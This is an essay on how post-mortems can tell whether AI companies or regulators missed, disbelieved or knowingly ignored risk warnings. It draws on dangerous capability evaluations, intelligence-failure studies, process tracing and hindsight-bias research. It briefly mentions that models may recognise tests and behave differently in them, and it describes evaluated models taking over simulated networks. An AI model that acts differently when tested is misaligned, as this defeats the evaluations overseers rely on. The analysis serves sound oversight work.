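# Missed Warnings and Deliberate Inaction in AI Risk Decisions

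## What separates a missed warning from a decision not to act

A warning about an AI system is a message, test result or alert from which someone could learn of a possible harm and do something about it. The companies that build AI models and the agencies that regulate them receive such warnings, but sometimes nothing changes afterwards. If harm follows, an investigation (a post-mortem) has to work out why nothing changed. The harm itself is little help, because it looks the same whether the people in charge never saw the warning, thought it was wrong, or accepted it and went ahead.

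Suppose an AI company plans to release a model on 1 June. On 12 May, its evaluation team tests the model on a simulated office network, and the model takes over the network without human help in four out of ten tries. The team writes up the result. On 1 June, the company releases the model as planned.

Somebody had to produce the report and deliver it to a person who could move the release date. That person then had to understand the report, believe it and act on it. A failure at any of these five steps would have left the date unchanged.

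| Step | How the report could stop there | Name for the stop |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Produced | The team never runs the network test, or gives the model so little time that it fails | Missed warning |
| Delivered | The report sits in a folder that the head of releases never opens | Missed warning |
| Understood | The head of releases sees "4/10" and takes it for a poor exam mark | Missed warning |
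| Believed | The head of releases grasps the finding but thinks it wrong, because the test network was far easier than a real one | Disbelieved warning |
| Acted on | The head of releases accepts the finding and keeps the date | Deliberate non-response |

Postponing a response also counts as a decision not to act, as when a head of releases accepts a finding but promises to come back to it in July.

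Paperwork can easily hide a failure of understanding, because a signature on a report shows little more than that the report was delivered. Companies sometimes write a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough to use. In the past, a good safety case was fair evidence that its writers understood the system. Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026) argue in *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* that this may no longer hold, because companies decide under time pressure and AI tools now produce documents that look coherent whether or not anyone has thought them through. They propose that the decision-maker sign a statement claiming to understand enough to make the decision and listing what they do not understand. Tests would back the claim by checking whether the decision-maker can explain the safety argument, reason with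 it, use it to make predictions, challenge it and revise it. The researchers worked through the idea for a fictional robot maker but have not yet tried out the tests.

### What a test can and cannot show

The test in the example is a dangerous capability evaluation, a check on whether a model can do something that could cause serious harm, such as help make a weapon or break into computers. Real evaluations are much like it. In April 2026 the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that evaluates AI models, tested Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview with a 32-step simulated attack on a small company network. The model finished the whole attack in 3 of 10 attempts and completed 22 steps on average. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a much better defended network in every completed run. The testers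 had switched off the models' cyber safeguards, so the result measures what the models can do, not what an ordinary customer could get them to do. A head of releases could use that difference, rightly or wrongly, as a reason to discount such a report.

Success in an evaluation shows that a model has a capability, but failure is much weaker evidence that it lacks one. *What AI evaluations for preventing catastrophic risks can and cannot do* (Barnett and Thiergart, 2024) gives the example of GPT-4 Turbo, an older OpenAI model, which at first exploited only 5% of a set of buffer overflows (programming errors that let an attacker write past the end of a block of memory). Other researchers then gave the same model better scaffolding (the software and tools around a model), and it exploited 71% of them at the first attempt and 100% with several attempts. In mid-2026, AISI reported that raising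 the limits testers set on computing power also changes how capable an AI agent appears to be.

A model's full ability is the best result that any method of prompting, tooling or further training would draw out of it. A test shows only the best result among the methods somebody tried, so it sets a lower bound on that ability. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) concludes that most evaluations lean towards underestimating the worst case. Models that recognise a test and behave differently in it make the problem worse.

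Barnett and Thiergart allow one partial exception. If evaluators are reliably better than attackers at drawing out a model's abilities, their failure to misuse it is some reassurance about human misuse, though Barnett and Thiergart doubt that current evaluations meet that condition. However, *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (2026) points out that gaps in testing create uncertainty and do not prove that a model has an undetected dangerous ability. Knowing that a model can do something is also little help in predicting when it will attempt it.

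A post-mortem should therefore treat positive and negative test results differently. Someone who dismissed a model's successful break-in can dispute its relevance, but can hardly deny that the model was capable of it. If the tests found nothing and disaster followed, the warning stopped at the first step, and the post-mortem should examine how much effort the team put into the tests and who set that level of effort.

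### Rules that tie a result to a response

A safety framework is a company's published rules on which test results require which safeguards. Twelve companies published or updated one in 2025, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026). Frameworks usually rely on if-then commitments, in which the company takes a stated measure if a model reaches a stated level of capability, called a threshold. The levels are not comparable between companies. In the versions that Bengio and colleagues compare, OpenAI's "High" level calls for safeguards and security controls, while Meta's "High" level rules out release.

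If the invented company had written a threshold for network attacks, keeping the release date without the required safeguards would have broken its own rule, and a post-mortem could establish that without guessing at anyone's motives. This works only if people agree beforehand on what the threshold means. *What Makes an Evaluation Useful?* (Gekker, Segal and colleagues, 2025) recommends settling thresholds while a test is still being designed, so that experts looking at the result can agree on whether the model has crossed them. If the argument about the threshold starts a week before release, it will be hard to tell honest doubt from unwillingness to act.

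Incident reports are the other common kind of warning. They document harm that building or using AI has already caused, directly or indirectly, so they can serve only as warnings of further harm. AISI published one about its own cyber testing in 2026, covering what happened, why it mattered and what the institute was doing about it.

### Five kinds of inaction

Political scientists use a broader term, "inaction", for the missing response. *Inaction and public policy* (McConnell and 't Hart, 2019) defines it as non-intervention, once or as a pattern, on an issue that is or might be someone's responsibility, where other plausible interventions did not take place. The word "plausible" keeps the definition from covering everything that nobody did. In the example, the company could have delayed the release by two weeks or limited the model to customers it had vetted. Dissolving the company was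 never a serious option, so not doing it is not inaction in any useful sense.

The definition covers both deliberate and accidental inaction, and people can be busy and still meet it. *Overlooking the obvious?* (Van der Heijden and Kuipers, 2026) builds on the definition and counts continuing a harmful policy as inaction when officials have signs of the harm and could step in. By the same reasoning, a release can be inaction on a warning even though it involves a great deal of activity. Both pairs of researchers write about governments, but the idea also applies to companies without much adjustment.

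McConnell and 't Hart distinguish five types. The AI examples are invented:

- Calculated inaction is a conscious choice not to act, or not to act now, perhaps because acting would cost too much or endanger another goal. The head of releases accepts the report, expects a rival to ship an equally capable model in June, and keeps the date.
- Ideological inaction comes from conviction. A minister accepts that models can break into networks but holds that the state has no business licensing software.
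- Imposed inaction happens when people see that they will not get the support they need from those with power. A regulator drafts a rule requiring network tests and shelves it, because parliament would vote it down.
- Reluctant inaction happens when the tools or resources are missing. A company learns of the danger after it has put the model online for anyone to download, and it cannot call the copies back.
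- Inadvertent inaction comes from limited attention and institutional blind spots. "Took over the network in four of ten tries" gets softer at each level of management and reaches the board as "cyber results in line with expectations".

McConnell and 't Hart warn that the choice of label is often disputable. A blind spot looks inadvertent, but an overloaded organisation may have sensible reasons for giving some issues low priority. A government that gives in to a powerful lobby may look reluctant even though it has also chosen the easiest course. Van der Heijden and Kuipers agree that the types are hard to tell apart in practice, since an official may deliberately ignore a problem because of a distorted understanding of it.

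The five steps avoid some of this trouble by locating where a warning stopped before anyone has to explain why. The stopping point can leave traces, such as dates and recipients. Investigators of intelligence failures work similarly. Motive still matters at the last step, and proving it takes separate evidence.

### Between missed and chosen

"Did they miss it or did they choose it?" is the natural thing to ask after a disaster, and it is too coarse.

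When people receive a warning but don't believe it, they have neither missed it nor decided not to act on it. The Therac-25 was a hospital radiation machine that killed and injured patients in the 1980s. According to *Unsafe at any AUC* (2026), overconfidence in its design, along with poor risk assessment by operators and regulators, led people to ignore or discount the incidents. Those who discounted the incidents had received the warnings but had not knowingly accepted the danger. McConnell and 't Hart's typology doesn't help much here, because it classes both beliefs that resist new evidence and failure to notice as inadvertent inaction.

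Disbelief can also be convenient. McConnell and 't Hart observe that decision-makers under pressure pay selective attention to reassuring information and put off decisions while searching for more information. One of van der Heijden and Kuipers's two cases is gas extraction in the Dutch province of Groningen. After an earthquake in 2012, the state mining inspectorate warned the responsible minister that extraction should stop as quickly and completely as possible. The minister ordered extensive new research and left the extraction plans unchanged, and extraction rose over the next two years. A minister could be expected to order more research whether they doubted the warning or believed it and wanted time.

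Some people believe a warning but lack the power to act on it. If the head of releases in the example cannot move the date, they have not declined anything, and the investigator should ask whether they passed the report on and to whom. The same warning can therefore be declined at one level of an organisation and missed at another. The Dutch tax authority wrongly accused thousands of parents of fraud and reclaimed their childcare benefits in full, often tens of thousands of euros. In 2014 some of its officials, uneasy about the consequences, raised the matter with the social affairs ministry. The officials who discussed it decided not to change the law, and the minister was allegedly never told explicitly about the discussion. If that is right, the officials declined a warning that the minister missed.

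A case is hardest to classify as missed or chosen when someone chose not to look before the danger appeared, and that choice later kept a warning from being produced or passed on. If the invented company had dropped the network test in February to save two weeks, everyone could truthfully have said in June that they had no warning. Groningen is a real example. In 1993 an advisory committee found that gas extraction could cause earthquakes and forecast, from limited observations, that they would be mild. Officials accepted the forecast and saw no need to investigate further.

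Such choices need not be cynical. Van der Heijden and Kuipers trace most of the filtering to what the economist Herbert Simon called decision premises, the goals, roles and reporting lines that officials take as given. A unit whose job is to recover money from fraud will tend to dismiss a parent's complaint as noise. On this account, much of the inaction is inadvertent at the time. Somebody once chose the goals and drew up the reporting lines, but often they will not have done so to avoid knowing about problems.

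### When declining is reasonable

Some warnings are false alarms, and even a correct one may not justify the response it seems to require. McConnell and 't Hart see no reason to assume in advance that action is better than inaction. Bengio and colleagues describe an "evidence dilemma" for governments, in which acting early can entrench measures that don't work and waiting for conclusive data can leave society vulnerable. Gekker and colleagues point out that overly strict tests hold back useful models and can erode the trust evaluators will need when a real danger appears.

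A rough calculation with invented figures shows when refusing to delay a release is defensible. Suppose a delay would cost $20 million, and attackers using the model might do $500 million of damage, half of which the delay would prevent. The delay is worth it if the chance of those attacks is above 8% (20 divided by 250). A head of releases who had good grounds to put the chance at 3% and kept the date decided reasonably, even if the attacks then happened. This is easy to forget afterwards because of hindsight bias, the tendency to see a known outcome as more foreseeable than it was.

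The calculation changes if the company counts only its own losses. Suppose a tenth of the damage falls on the company and the rest on the owners of the networks. Delaying is then cheaper for the company only if the chance of attack is above 80%. The company could accept everything in the report, put the chance at 50%, and still find it cheaper to release. Bengio and colleagues describe this mismatch as a market failure and add that a company that delays for more testing risks losing customers to less cautious competitors.

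The remedy therefore depends on where the warning stopped. If people missed it, the organisation needs better tests or a better way for testers to reach whoever sets the release date. The company in the last calculation had a good report and a reason to ignore it, so more tests would not have helped. It needed different incentives, such as liability for damage to others, or someone with the authority to stop the release who was not responsible for meeting the date. If decision-makers did not believe the warning, a second team should probably repeat the test under more realistic conditions. If the problem began in February, when somebody dropped the network test from the schedule, the remedy is a rule about which tests a company may not skip.

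## How intelligence post-mortems locate where a warning stopped

Governments investigated failed warnings long before AI companies existed, mostly after surprise attacks, and intelligence scholars have developed several methods for doing so. These methods are good at establishing whether a warning existed and who received it, but much weaker at establishing how the recipient interpreted it.

### Pearl Harbor and the lost signals

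On 7 December 1941 Japan attacked the US naval base at Pearl Harbor in Hawaii. The attack surprised the United States even though its codebreakers could read secret Japanese messages. *Pearl Harbor* (Wohlstetter, 1962) explains that true signs of the attack, called signals, lay among a much larger number of irrelevant or misleading ones, called noise. Bureaucracy slowed some of the signals, and secrecy rules blocked others. Most of these warnings stopped at delivery or understanding, two of the five steps. This explanation is less dramatic than those of people who blamed negligent commanders or suspected a plot by President Roosevelt.

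An investigator using this approach reconstructs, message by message, what each office knew and when. This can establish whether the information existed and who held it. However, people can confidently call a piece of information a "signal" only once they know about the attack, so the method is prone to hindsight bias. The investigator also learns little about why someone who held useful information did nothing with it.

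The economist Thomas Schelling identified other causes of surprise in his foreword to Wohlstetter's book, quoted in SKMurphy's *Thomas Schelling on Strategic Surprise* (2018). They include procrastination, decisions that drag on because of internal disagreement, and dangers that everyone assumes somebody else is handling. In an essay for Centrum Balticum, James Wirtz, a professor at the US Naval Postgraduate School, describes the last of these at Pearl Harbor, where officials in Washington and Hawaii received the assessments but each seemed to think that someone else saw the whole picture and would respond.

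Betts (1978), in *Analysis, War, and Decision*, argued that major failures come mostly from the psychology of leaders, who often hear correct estimates and dismiss them. Kitchens, in *Crisis and Intelligence*, quotes his view that collectors of raw information seldom make the most crucial mistakes, analysts occasionally do, and decision-makers most often do. Betts held this view for decades, and the CIA's review of his 2007 book, *Enemies of Intelligence*, quotes him as writing that "failures occur more often at the consuming than the producing end."

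If Betts is right, the investigation begins in earnest when someone finds a good report in the files. He also warned that analysis and decision are not separate stages. Leaders' questions affect what analysts look for, and analysts learn which answers leaders will reject. The five steps can therefore repeat, and an investigator may have to go through them for each exchange between leaders and analysts. "Dismiss" is also ambiguous, since it can mean that a leader thinks an estimate is wrong or would rather not deal with it.

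### Failures by level of command

In *Military Misfortunes* (1990), the historians Eliot Cohen and John Gooch offered a way to analyze a failure without picking a single culprit. The investigator first states exactly what the failure was, then lists the critical tasks that people left undone or did badly. A matrix shows levels of command down the side and these tasks across the top. Its cells record what each level did or failed to do on each task, and arrows between them trace how one failure led to another.

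Here is such a matrix for a new version of the invented AI company, in which attackers use the released model in July:

| Level | Test the model on networks | Pass the result on | Decide on the release |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Board | Cuts the testing budget in February | Never asks for cyber results | Approves 1 June on a one-line summary |
| Head of releases | Agrees to a two-day test | Shortens the report to "no blocking issues" | Keeps the date |
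| Evaluation team | Finds the network takeover but calls the result preliminary | Sends the report without marking it urgent | Has no say |

The events that led to the disaster begin in the top left cell, with the budget cut. The cut shortened the test, so the team was cautious about its finding, and the head of releases used that caution as an excuse to leave the finding out of the summary. As a result, the board missed a warning in May that it had weakened in February. An inquiry that stopped at the last signature on the release would not have found this.

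The matrix depends heavily on which tasks the investigator chooses. If the matrix has no column for testing, the staff appear to have failed a blameless board. "Keeps the date" also goes into the same cell whether the head of releases thought the finding was wrong or accepted it.

### When leaders act on warnings

In *Intelligence and Surprise Attack* (2013), the political scientist Erik Dahl asks why some warnings get a response. He distinguishes strategic warnings, which are broad and long-term, from tactical warnings, which are specific about time and place. Leaders usually ask for better strategic warning, but Dahl argues that they act on tactical warnings, provided they are also ready to hear and believe them. In another study, Dahl compared Pearl Harbor with the Battle of Midway six months later. Before Midway, codebreakers identified the target and the approximate date, and Admiral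 Nimitz trusted them enough to set an ambush.

Bjørn Grønning and Stig Stenslie of the Norwegian Intelligence School have since edited a book of 16 warning cases. In *Contemporary Intelligence Warning Cases*, Proctor (2025) reviews the book and finds that none of the cases contradicts Dahl and that they generally support the emphasis on tactical warning and receptivity. In one case that adds to Dahl's account, strategic warnings about hostile buyers of sensitive companies led Norway to create a legal framework for blocking such sales. When a firm with Russian connections tried to buy the engine maker Bergen, the government could act on the tactical warning because it already had the legal power.

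For an AI company, "models are getting better at hacking" is a strategic warning, while "this model took over our test network, and we release it on 1 June" is a tactical one. Ignoring the strategic warning is partly excusable because it's so vague that it's hard to say what anyone should have done about it on a given day. If leaders ignored the tactical warning, the investigator should look at their receptivity. Blaming unreceptiveness is circular if the only evidence for it is that the leader did nothing. Better evidence would be how the same leader treated other reports from the same team.

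### Whose job is it to convince?

Christoph Meyer, Chiara De Franco and Florian Otto treat warning as a form of persuasion in *Warning about War* (2020). *The Warning Renaissance* (Proctor, 2024) reports that they define it as communication meant to make someone more aware of an impending threat to something they value. Proctor finds that most of the literature goes further and counts a warning as successful only if it is convincing or detailed enough to enable preventive action. Henry Kissinger, the former US national security adviser, reputedly told an analyst, "You warned me, but you didn't convince me."

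One objection to requiring that a warning persuade is that it moves the blame from the leader to the person who gave the warning. A leader who doesn't want to act can claim to be unconvinced, and the analyst can hardly prove otherwise. The requirement is also hard to reconcile with the rule, common in Western intelligence services, that analysts should not recommend policy. Proctor discusses a US military handbook that instead defines a successful warning as one that enables a decision, including a decision not to act. By that standard, deliberate inaction does not show that the warning failed.

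Dahl, writing about Covid-19, objects to making things too easy for analysts and says they should push harder if they think nobody is listening. That seems like good advice for people who write warnings, but whether they persuaded the recipient is a poor test of who is to blame. A fairer test is whether a recipient who wanted to know about the danger could have learned of it from what the analysts provided. A recipient can reasonably complain of not being convinced if the analysts hedged the finding so heavily that its meaning was unclear, but not if the finding was plain and the recipient asked no questions.

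### Type A and Type B failures

Grønning and Stenslie also see limits to the analysts' duty to persuade, and their book divides responsibility between the intelligence service and policymakers. In a Type A failure, the intelligence service fails to detect a threat or to communicate a warning. In a Type B failure, policymakers do not act on the warning they receive.

Documents can often show which type a case is, because a dated warning with a named recipient rules out a pure Type A failure. But Proctor notes in a review of the book that some chapters never state the type and that some cases are debatable.

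The more serious problem is that Type B covers too much. Before Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022, American agencies gave detailed and accurate warnings. *Beyond the Binary* (Ikani, 2025) recounts that Paris and Berlin remained unconvinced, partly because American intelligence had been wrong about Iraq two decades earlier. The head of Germany's foreign intelligence service was in Kyiv when the invasion began and had a difficult journey out overland. An intelligence chief who believed the warning is unlikely to have made that trip, so it is good evidence of disbelief.

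The Biden administration fully accepted the same warning. Yet the most consequential sanctions and most of the increase in lethal aid came only after the invasion, as a former US intelligence officer complains in The Cipher Brief. Some of that delay may have been sensible, since threatened sanctions stop working as a deterrent once they are imposed. If these delays are Type B failures, the category includes both Berlin's disbelief and the decision of people who believed the warning to wait. Ikani counts the American side as a success because leaders accepted and understood the warning.

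A single label therefore can't show whether the people in charge missed a warning, disbelieved it or chose not to act on it. KCSI's *Born to Warn*, in which Grønning and Stenslie introduce their book, mentions that people can miss, misjudge or dismiss signs of a threat. The two types do not distinguish between these possibilities.

### Ikani's three scores

Ikani, of Leiden University, wants to replace "success" or "failure" with three separate scores. The analytical score depends on whether analysts understood the threat accurately and in time. The process score depends on whether the warning reached people who could act on it while acting could still help. At Pearl Harbor, the last warnings arrived on the morning of the attack, when it may have been too late for effective military action.

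The political score measures receptivity. Leaders can reject a warning and still score well if they take it seriously and reject it on its substance. Careerism, competing interests and attachment to existing plans lower the score. Before the attacks of 11 September 2001, for example, US leaders had built their security policy around missile defence and were unreceptive to warnings about terrorists.

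Each dimension has five degrees, shortened here:

| Degree | Analytical | Process | Political |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Full success | Accurate judgement of the threat | Effective delivery | Leaders accept the warning and consider action, with enough time |
| Near success | Minor inaccuracies | Minor delays, still time to act | Slight ambiguity, but effective options remain |
| Moderate success or failure | Gaps or some wrong interpretations | Delay or confusion limits the options | Bias or low receptivity limits the options, but some action follows |
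| Significant failure | Incomplete, inaccurate or vague warning | Too late for the full range of options | Limited action, because of bias, competing interests or unclear responsibility |
| Complete failure | No meaningful warning in time | Leaders do not get it in time to act | Leaders do not understand it, have no options or cannot agree |

Russia's interference in the 2016 US election shows why it is useful to score analysis and process separately. American agencies knew by 2015 that Russian hackers were inside the Democratic Party's computers, and Ikani scores the analysis as a full success. Then an FBI agent rang the party's switchboard, and the operator put the call through to a general help desk. The agent later reached a junior employee, who doubted that the caller was from the FBI and wrote a brief memo that alarmed nobody, so the party's leaders missed the warning. The party did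 not cooperate fully until June 2016, and WikiLeaks published 20,000 emails in July. Ikani scores the process as a significant failure.

#### The United Kingdom before Covid-19

Ikani used eight public records to score the British government's performance before and during the Covid-19 pandemic. They included risk assessments, reports on emergency exercises and evidence to official inquiries. The aim was to find out who issued which warnings, when and to whom.

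The analytical evidence begins with a 2010 national risk assessment, which put a major public health catastrophe in the top tier of threats. The 2011 pandemic strategy assumed that the disease would be influenza. In 2016 the government rehearsed for a pandemic in the exercises Alice and Cygnus, and the reports found that preparations were not sufficient for a severe one. A leaked 2018 assessment rated the impact of pandemic influenza at 5 out of 5, but that of newly identified infectious diseases at only 3. Covid-19 spread more easily from people without symptoms than influenza does, and doctors had no existing antiviral drugs for it. Officials had warned of a pandemic but planned for a different disease, which Ikani scores as a significant failure.

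Ikani scores the process as a complete failure, based on a 2021 parliamentary report and evidence to the later public inquiry. Ministers received scientific advice without a clear structure, and departments had no protocols for sharing information. Important data did not circulate properly between government bodies, a weakness the Cygnus report had already identified. Officials and advisers also accepted too easily the idea that a managed spread of the virus would produce herd immunity.

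The political score is also a significant failure. Ministers underestimated the virus and worried about the economy and how the public would react to lockdowns and masks. The government's chief scientific adviser recorded Prime Minister Boris Johnson as saying they should "let it rip". The government did eventually act, which is presumably why the score isn't lower.

Other investigators could reasonably score the case differently. Ikani puts groupthink about herd immunity under process, but it could just as well count as bad analysis or political disbelief. The complete failure of process is also hard to reconcile with the finding that the government had a culture of ignoring scientific advice, because ministers can't ignore advice that never reaches them.

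A bigger difficulty for attribution is that the political score combines decisions made years apart. The exercise reports warned the government that its preparations were inadequate, and the parliamentary report found that long-term preparation tended to lose out to short-term demands. That looks like a choice to put the work off, though proving it would take evidence of who read the reports. By contrast, Johnson later admitted that he "should have twigged" sooner how serious the virus was, which suggests that in early 2020 he had misunderstood or disbelieved the warnings.

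Ikani's account of the European Union before Russia annexed Crimea in 2014 has the same problem. Some officials dismissed the Polish and Swedish foreign ministers' warnings as paranoid, while countries such as Germany and Italy resisted the warnings because they had energy ties with Russia. A single political score of "significant failure" covers both responses. To separate disbelief from refusal, an investigator can keep Ikani's first two dimensions but should split the third into understanding, belief and action, and score each decision separately.

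### Disasters are a biased sample

Researchers have mostly used these methods to study disasters. Wirtz reports a common criticism that scholars in the field choose cases by their outcome and so cannot learn what separates failure from success. In an interview on the US Army War College's War Room podcast, Betts discussed how successes such as thwarted attacks far outnumber failures but attract less attention. Even studies that set out to include successes can have the same problem. In a roundtable published by ISSF, a forum for security scholars, Keren Yarhi-Milo asked whether one such book could support general conclusions, because the wars it examined had all begun with a successful surprise.

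Suppose an inquiry finds that warnings preceded nine of ten disasters, but similar warnings also came in 200 of 1,000 comparable periods when nothing happened. Disaster then followed 9 of 209 warnings, or about 4%. That is far higher than the rate without a warning (1 in 801), so the warnings did contain information, but a leader who ignored one would usually have been right. In the earlier example, delaying the model's release made sense only if the chance of an attack was above 8%, so a warning with this record would not have justified a delay by itself.

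Someone who studies only the ten disasters cannot do this calculation. A post-mortem should therefore count how many similar warnings the same person received and what happened after the others.

But a forecaster can be right most of the time without being useful. A footnote in Betts's article repeats a story about a British Foreign Office researcher who served from 1903 to 1950. Each year he denied his worried colleagues' predictions of war, and he was "only wrong twice".

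False alarms are also difficult to count, because a warning that works can look like one. If analysts predict an attack and the enemy cancels it because it has lost the element of surprise, the prediction turns out false. An AI company that delays a release to fix a dangerous weakness may never learn whether anyone would have exploited it. Some of the 200 warnings in the calculation could have been successes.

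False alarms make later warnings harder to believe. Israel's military command thought an attack was more likely in May 1973 than it did that October, when Egypt and Syria did attack. The chief of staff, David Elazar, had been wrong in May and, according to Betts's notes, could no longer argue effectively against the intelligence officers when he was right in October.

Analysts and leaders face different incentives. Proctor cites the view that people forgive a false alarm more easily than a failure to warn, which would encourage analysts to warn early, though other writers consider either error damaging. The former officer in The Cipher Brief describes the opposite pressure on leaders, who suffer visible personal consequences if they act on a mistaken warning but share the blame with colleagues and predecessors if they ignore a correct one. If both views are right, analysts will tend to warn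 too readily and leaders to wait too long.

*Probabilistic Warnings in National Security Crises* models an analyst who must either alert a leader now or wait for more signals. The best time to warn depends on how quickly the crisis is moving as well as how strong the signals are. An investigator should therefore treat a late warning as a decision too, and find out what the analyst expected to learn by waiting.

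Researchers study over-reaction much less than under-reaction, but it can do just as much harm. In 2009 the World Health Organization correctly judged that swine flu would spread widely but was slow to make clear that it was no deadlier than ordinary flu, and many countries over-reacted. In April 2010, aviation authorities closed northern European airspace because of volcanic ash from Iceland. Flights fell by more than 80% within three days, and the closure disrupted 10 million passengers' plans and cost the industry more than $1.7 billion. At first, the authorities' guidance was to avoid ash at any concentration. As the costs mounted, they changed how they measured the ash and gradually let flights resume.

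Both kinds of error can come from the same causes. People apply the lessons of the last crisis to a new one that only looks similar, as when experience with the much deadlier bird flu shaped the response to swine flu. An agency responsible for a single danger tends to overlook the costs of preventing it, and may miss a new danger outside its remit. Inquiries into disasters usually recommend issuing more warnings and acting on them more readily. Organisations that always followed this advice would make more mistakes like the ash closure, and would eventually have more warnings than they could act on.

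## What evidence shows that inaction was chosen

Splitting Ikani's political score into understanding, belief and action creates a problem of proof, because delivery logs don't record what the reader thought of a report. The investigator has to infer that from what the reader wrote, said and did, while already knowing the outcome.

### Four tests for a piece of evidence

Process tracing uses detailed evidence from a single case to decide between rival explanations of it. In *Understanding Process Tracing*, Collier (2011) distinguishes four tests, based on whether a piece of evidence would have to exist if the explanation were true and whether finding it would be enough to establish the explanation.

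The table applies them to the invented AI company from earlier, to test the explanation that the head of releases understood and believed the 12 May report but still chose to keep the 1 June release date.

| Test | Invented evidence | If the investigator finds it | If not |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Straw in the wind | The head of releases earns a bonus if the model ships by June | Choice becomes slightly more plausible | Choice becomes slightly less plausible |
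| Hoop | A log shows delivery to the head of releases before 1 June | Choice remains possible | Choice is ruled out, unless the news arrived another way |
| Smoking gun | A written reply: "I accept the finding, but we can't move 1 June" | Choice is close to certain | Little changes, because people often decide by phone |
| Doubly decisive | On a compulsory form, the head of releases ticked "agree with the finding, release anyway" and not "unread" or "disagree" | Choice is close to certain and its rivals drop out | A tick in another box rules choice out |

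The form would settle the matter only if people filled it in honestly, and few companies are likely to have one. Collier notes that a single piece of evidence rarely confirms one explanation and rules out the others. Investigators more often combine weaker tests until one explanation is left.

Which test a piece of evidence provides depends on what the investigator assumes. Collier's running example is the Sherlock Holmes story "Silver Blaze", in which a racehorse trainer dies carrying an unusual surgical knife. The knife is a smoking gun for a plan to injure a horse if the investigator assumes nobody would carry it for any other reason, but only a straw in the wind if the investigator just finds it odd.

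A rule changed after a test result is similarly ambiguous. Suppose a company's safety framework required a delay if the model took over the test network in at least three of ten tries. The model succeeded four times, and the company then raised the limit to five. If a committee had scheduled that change before the test, it means little. If nobody had discussed a change until the head of releases opened the document after the result came in, it is hard to see how that person could have missed the result. They could still have doubted that it showed a real danger, since someone who thinks the test network is too easy might honestly want a higher limit.

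Collier suggests starting with a timeline and only then asking which tests apply. In this example, the dates do most of the work.

### Putting numbers on the evidence

Fairfield and Charman (2017), in *Explicit Bayesian Analysis for Process Tracing*, think the four categories are unnecessary, because evidence supports an explanation to a greater or lesser degree. They measure the degree with a likelihood ratio, which is how many times more probable the evidence is under one explanation than under another. Bayes' rule then says how far to change one's mind:

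odds after the evidence = odds before the evidence × likelihood ratio

The numbers in this example are invented. Before opening the files, an investigator thinks the head of releases is three times as likely to have missed the report as to have chosen not to act on it, so the odds that the inaction was chosen are 1 to 3. The investigator then finds a log showing that the report was delivered, which is twice as probable if the head of releases chose not to act than if they missed the report. The investigator also finds a reply saying that the release date can't move, which is eight times as probable if the inaction was chosen. Multiplying the starting odds by these two ratios gives 1/3 × 2 × 8 = 16/3, or a probability of about 84% that the inaction was chosen.

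That figure is too high because it counts the delivery twice. Once the investigator has the reply, the log adds nothing, because the reply already shows that the report arrived. The correct odds are 1/3 × 8 = 8/3, a probability of about 73%.

Suppose 400 companies were in the same position. In 100 of them, the head of releases chose not to act, and in the other 300, the head of releases missed the warning. The report arrived in all of the first 100 but in only 150 of the other 300. There is a reply about the date in 40 cases from the first group and 15 from the second. The 15 people in the second group mistook "4/10" for a poor exam mark and replied that the date stood. An investigator who has such a reply is therefore looking at one of 55 cases, of which 40 (73%) are choices. Checking the delivery log would not rule out any of the 55, because the report arrived in all of them.

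Fairfield and Charman's general rule is to judge each new piece of evidence as if the earlier pieces were already known. Applied properly, the rule gives the same answer whatever the order of the evidence. If the investigator starts with the log, the log has a ratio of 2 and the reply then has a ratio of only 4 (40 in 100 against 15 in 150), so the product is again 8.

They also insist on comparing an explanation with specific rivals, and the example leaves out people who read the report and thought it was wrong. These people also count as "not chosen". Suppose we add 200 of them, and 40 also replied that the date couldn't move. The investigator now has 95 possible cases, of which 40 are choices and 40 are disbelief, so the probability of choice falls to 42%. A reply that mentions only the date is good evidence that the warning was not missed, but it can't distinguish disbelief from choice.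 To distinguish them, the investigator needs something the head of releases wrote about the finding itself.

If the head of releases tells an inquiry that they never saw the warning report, that is very weak evidence that they didn't, because someone who had knowingly released a dangerous model would have good reason to say the same. An admission of having read the report is stronger evidence, because it harms the person who makes it.

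Real investigators would have to guess most of these ratios, and Fairfield and Charman accept that the numbers are partly arbitrary. They suggest treating evidence as decisive at a ratio of about 1,000, which few emails will reach. *Understanding Bayesianism* responds to some political scientists who doubt that the method is worth the effort. The method is probably most useful when two investigators reach different conclusions, because they can compare their ratios and may find that they disagree about only one email.

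### Hindsight bias

Anyone estimating these ratios after a disaster knows that it happened. In *Hindsight bias*, the psychologist Baruch Fischhoff writes that Wohlstetter's book on Pearl Harbor strongly influenced the first experiments on how this knowledge affects people's judgement.

Fischhoff published those experiments in 1975, and *Hindsight ≠ foresight* (Fischhoff, 2003) reprints the paper. In the first experiment, students in Israel read about 150 words on an unfamiliar event, such as a war that began in 1814 between British forces and the Gurkhas of Nepal. They then estimated the probability of four possible outcomes. One group read only the passage. Each of four other groups read the passage with a final sentence stating that one of the outcomes had happened, which was false for three of those groups.

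Students who didn't know the outcome gave a British victory a 33.8% chance on average, while those who had read that the British won gave it 57.2%. Reading the false statement that the Gurkhas won also raised the estimate for that outcome, from 21.3% to 38.4%. Fischhoff ran the experiment six times, using four events. In all 24 comparisons, students who had read that an outcome occurred rated it as more likely, by an average of 10.8 percentage points.

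Knowing the outcome also changed which facts seemed to matter. One sentence in the passage said that British officers learned caution only after sharp reverses. Students rated its relevance on a seven-point scale, averaging 5.78 if they had read that the British won and 4.11 if they had read that the Gurkhas won. The facts an inquiry identifies as "signals" can likewise seem more important once the outcome is known.

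In the second experiment, Fischhoff asked 80 students to answer as they would have without knowing the outcome. They still rated the outcome 9.2 points higher than students who didn't know it. In the third experiment, which is closest to the work of an inquiry, 94 students guessed how students who had not learned the outcome had answered. Those who knew the outcome guessed 8.7 points higher than those who did not.

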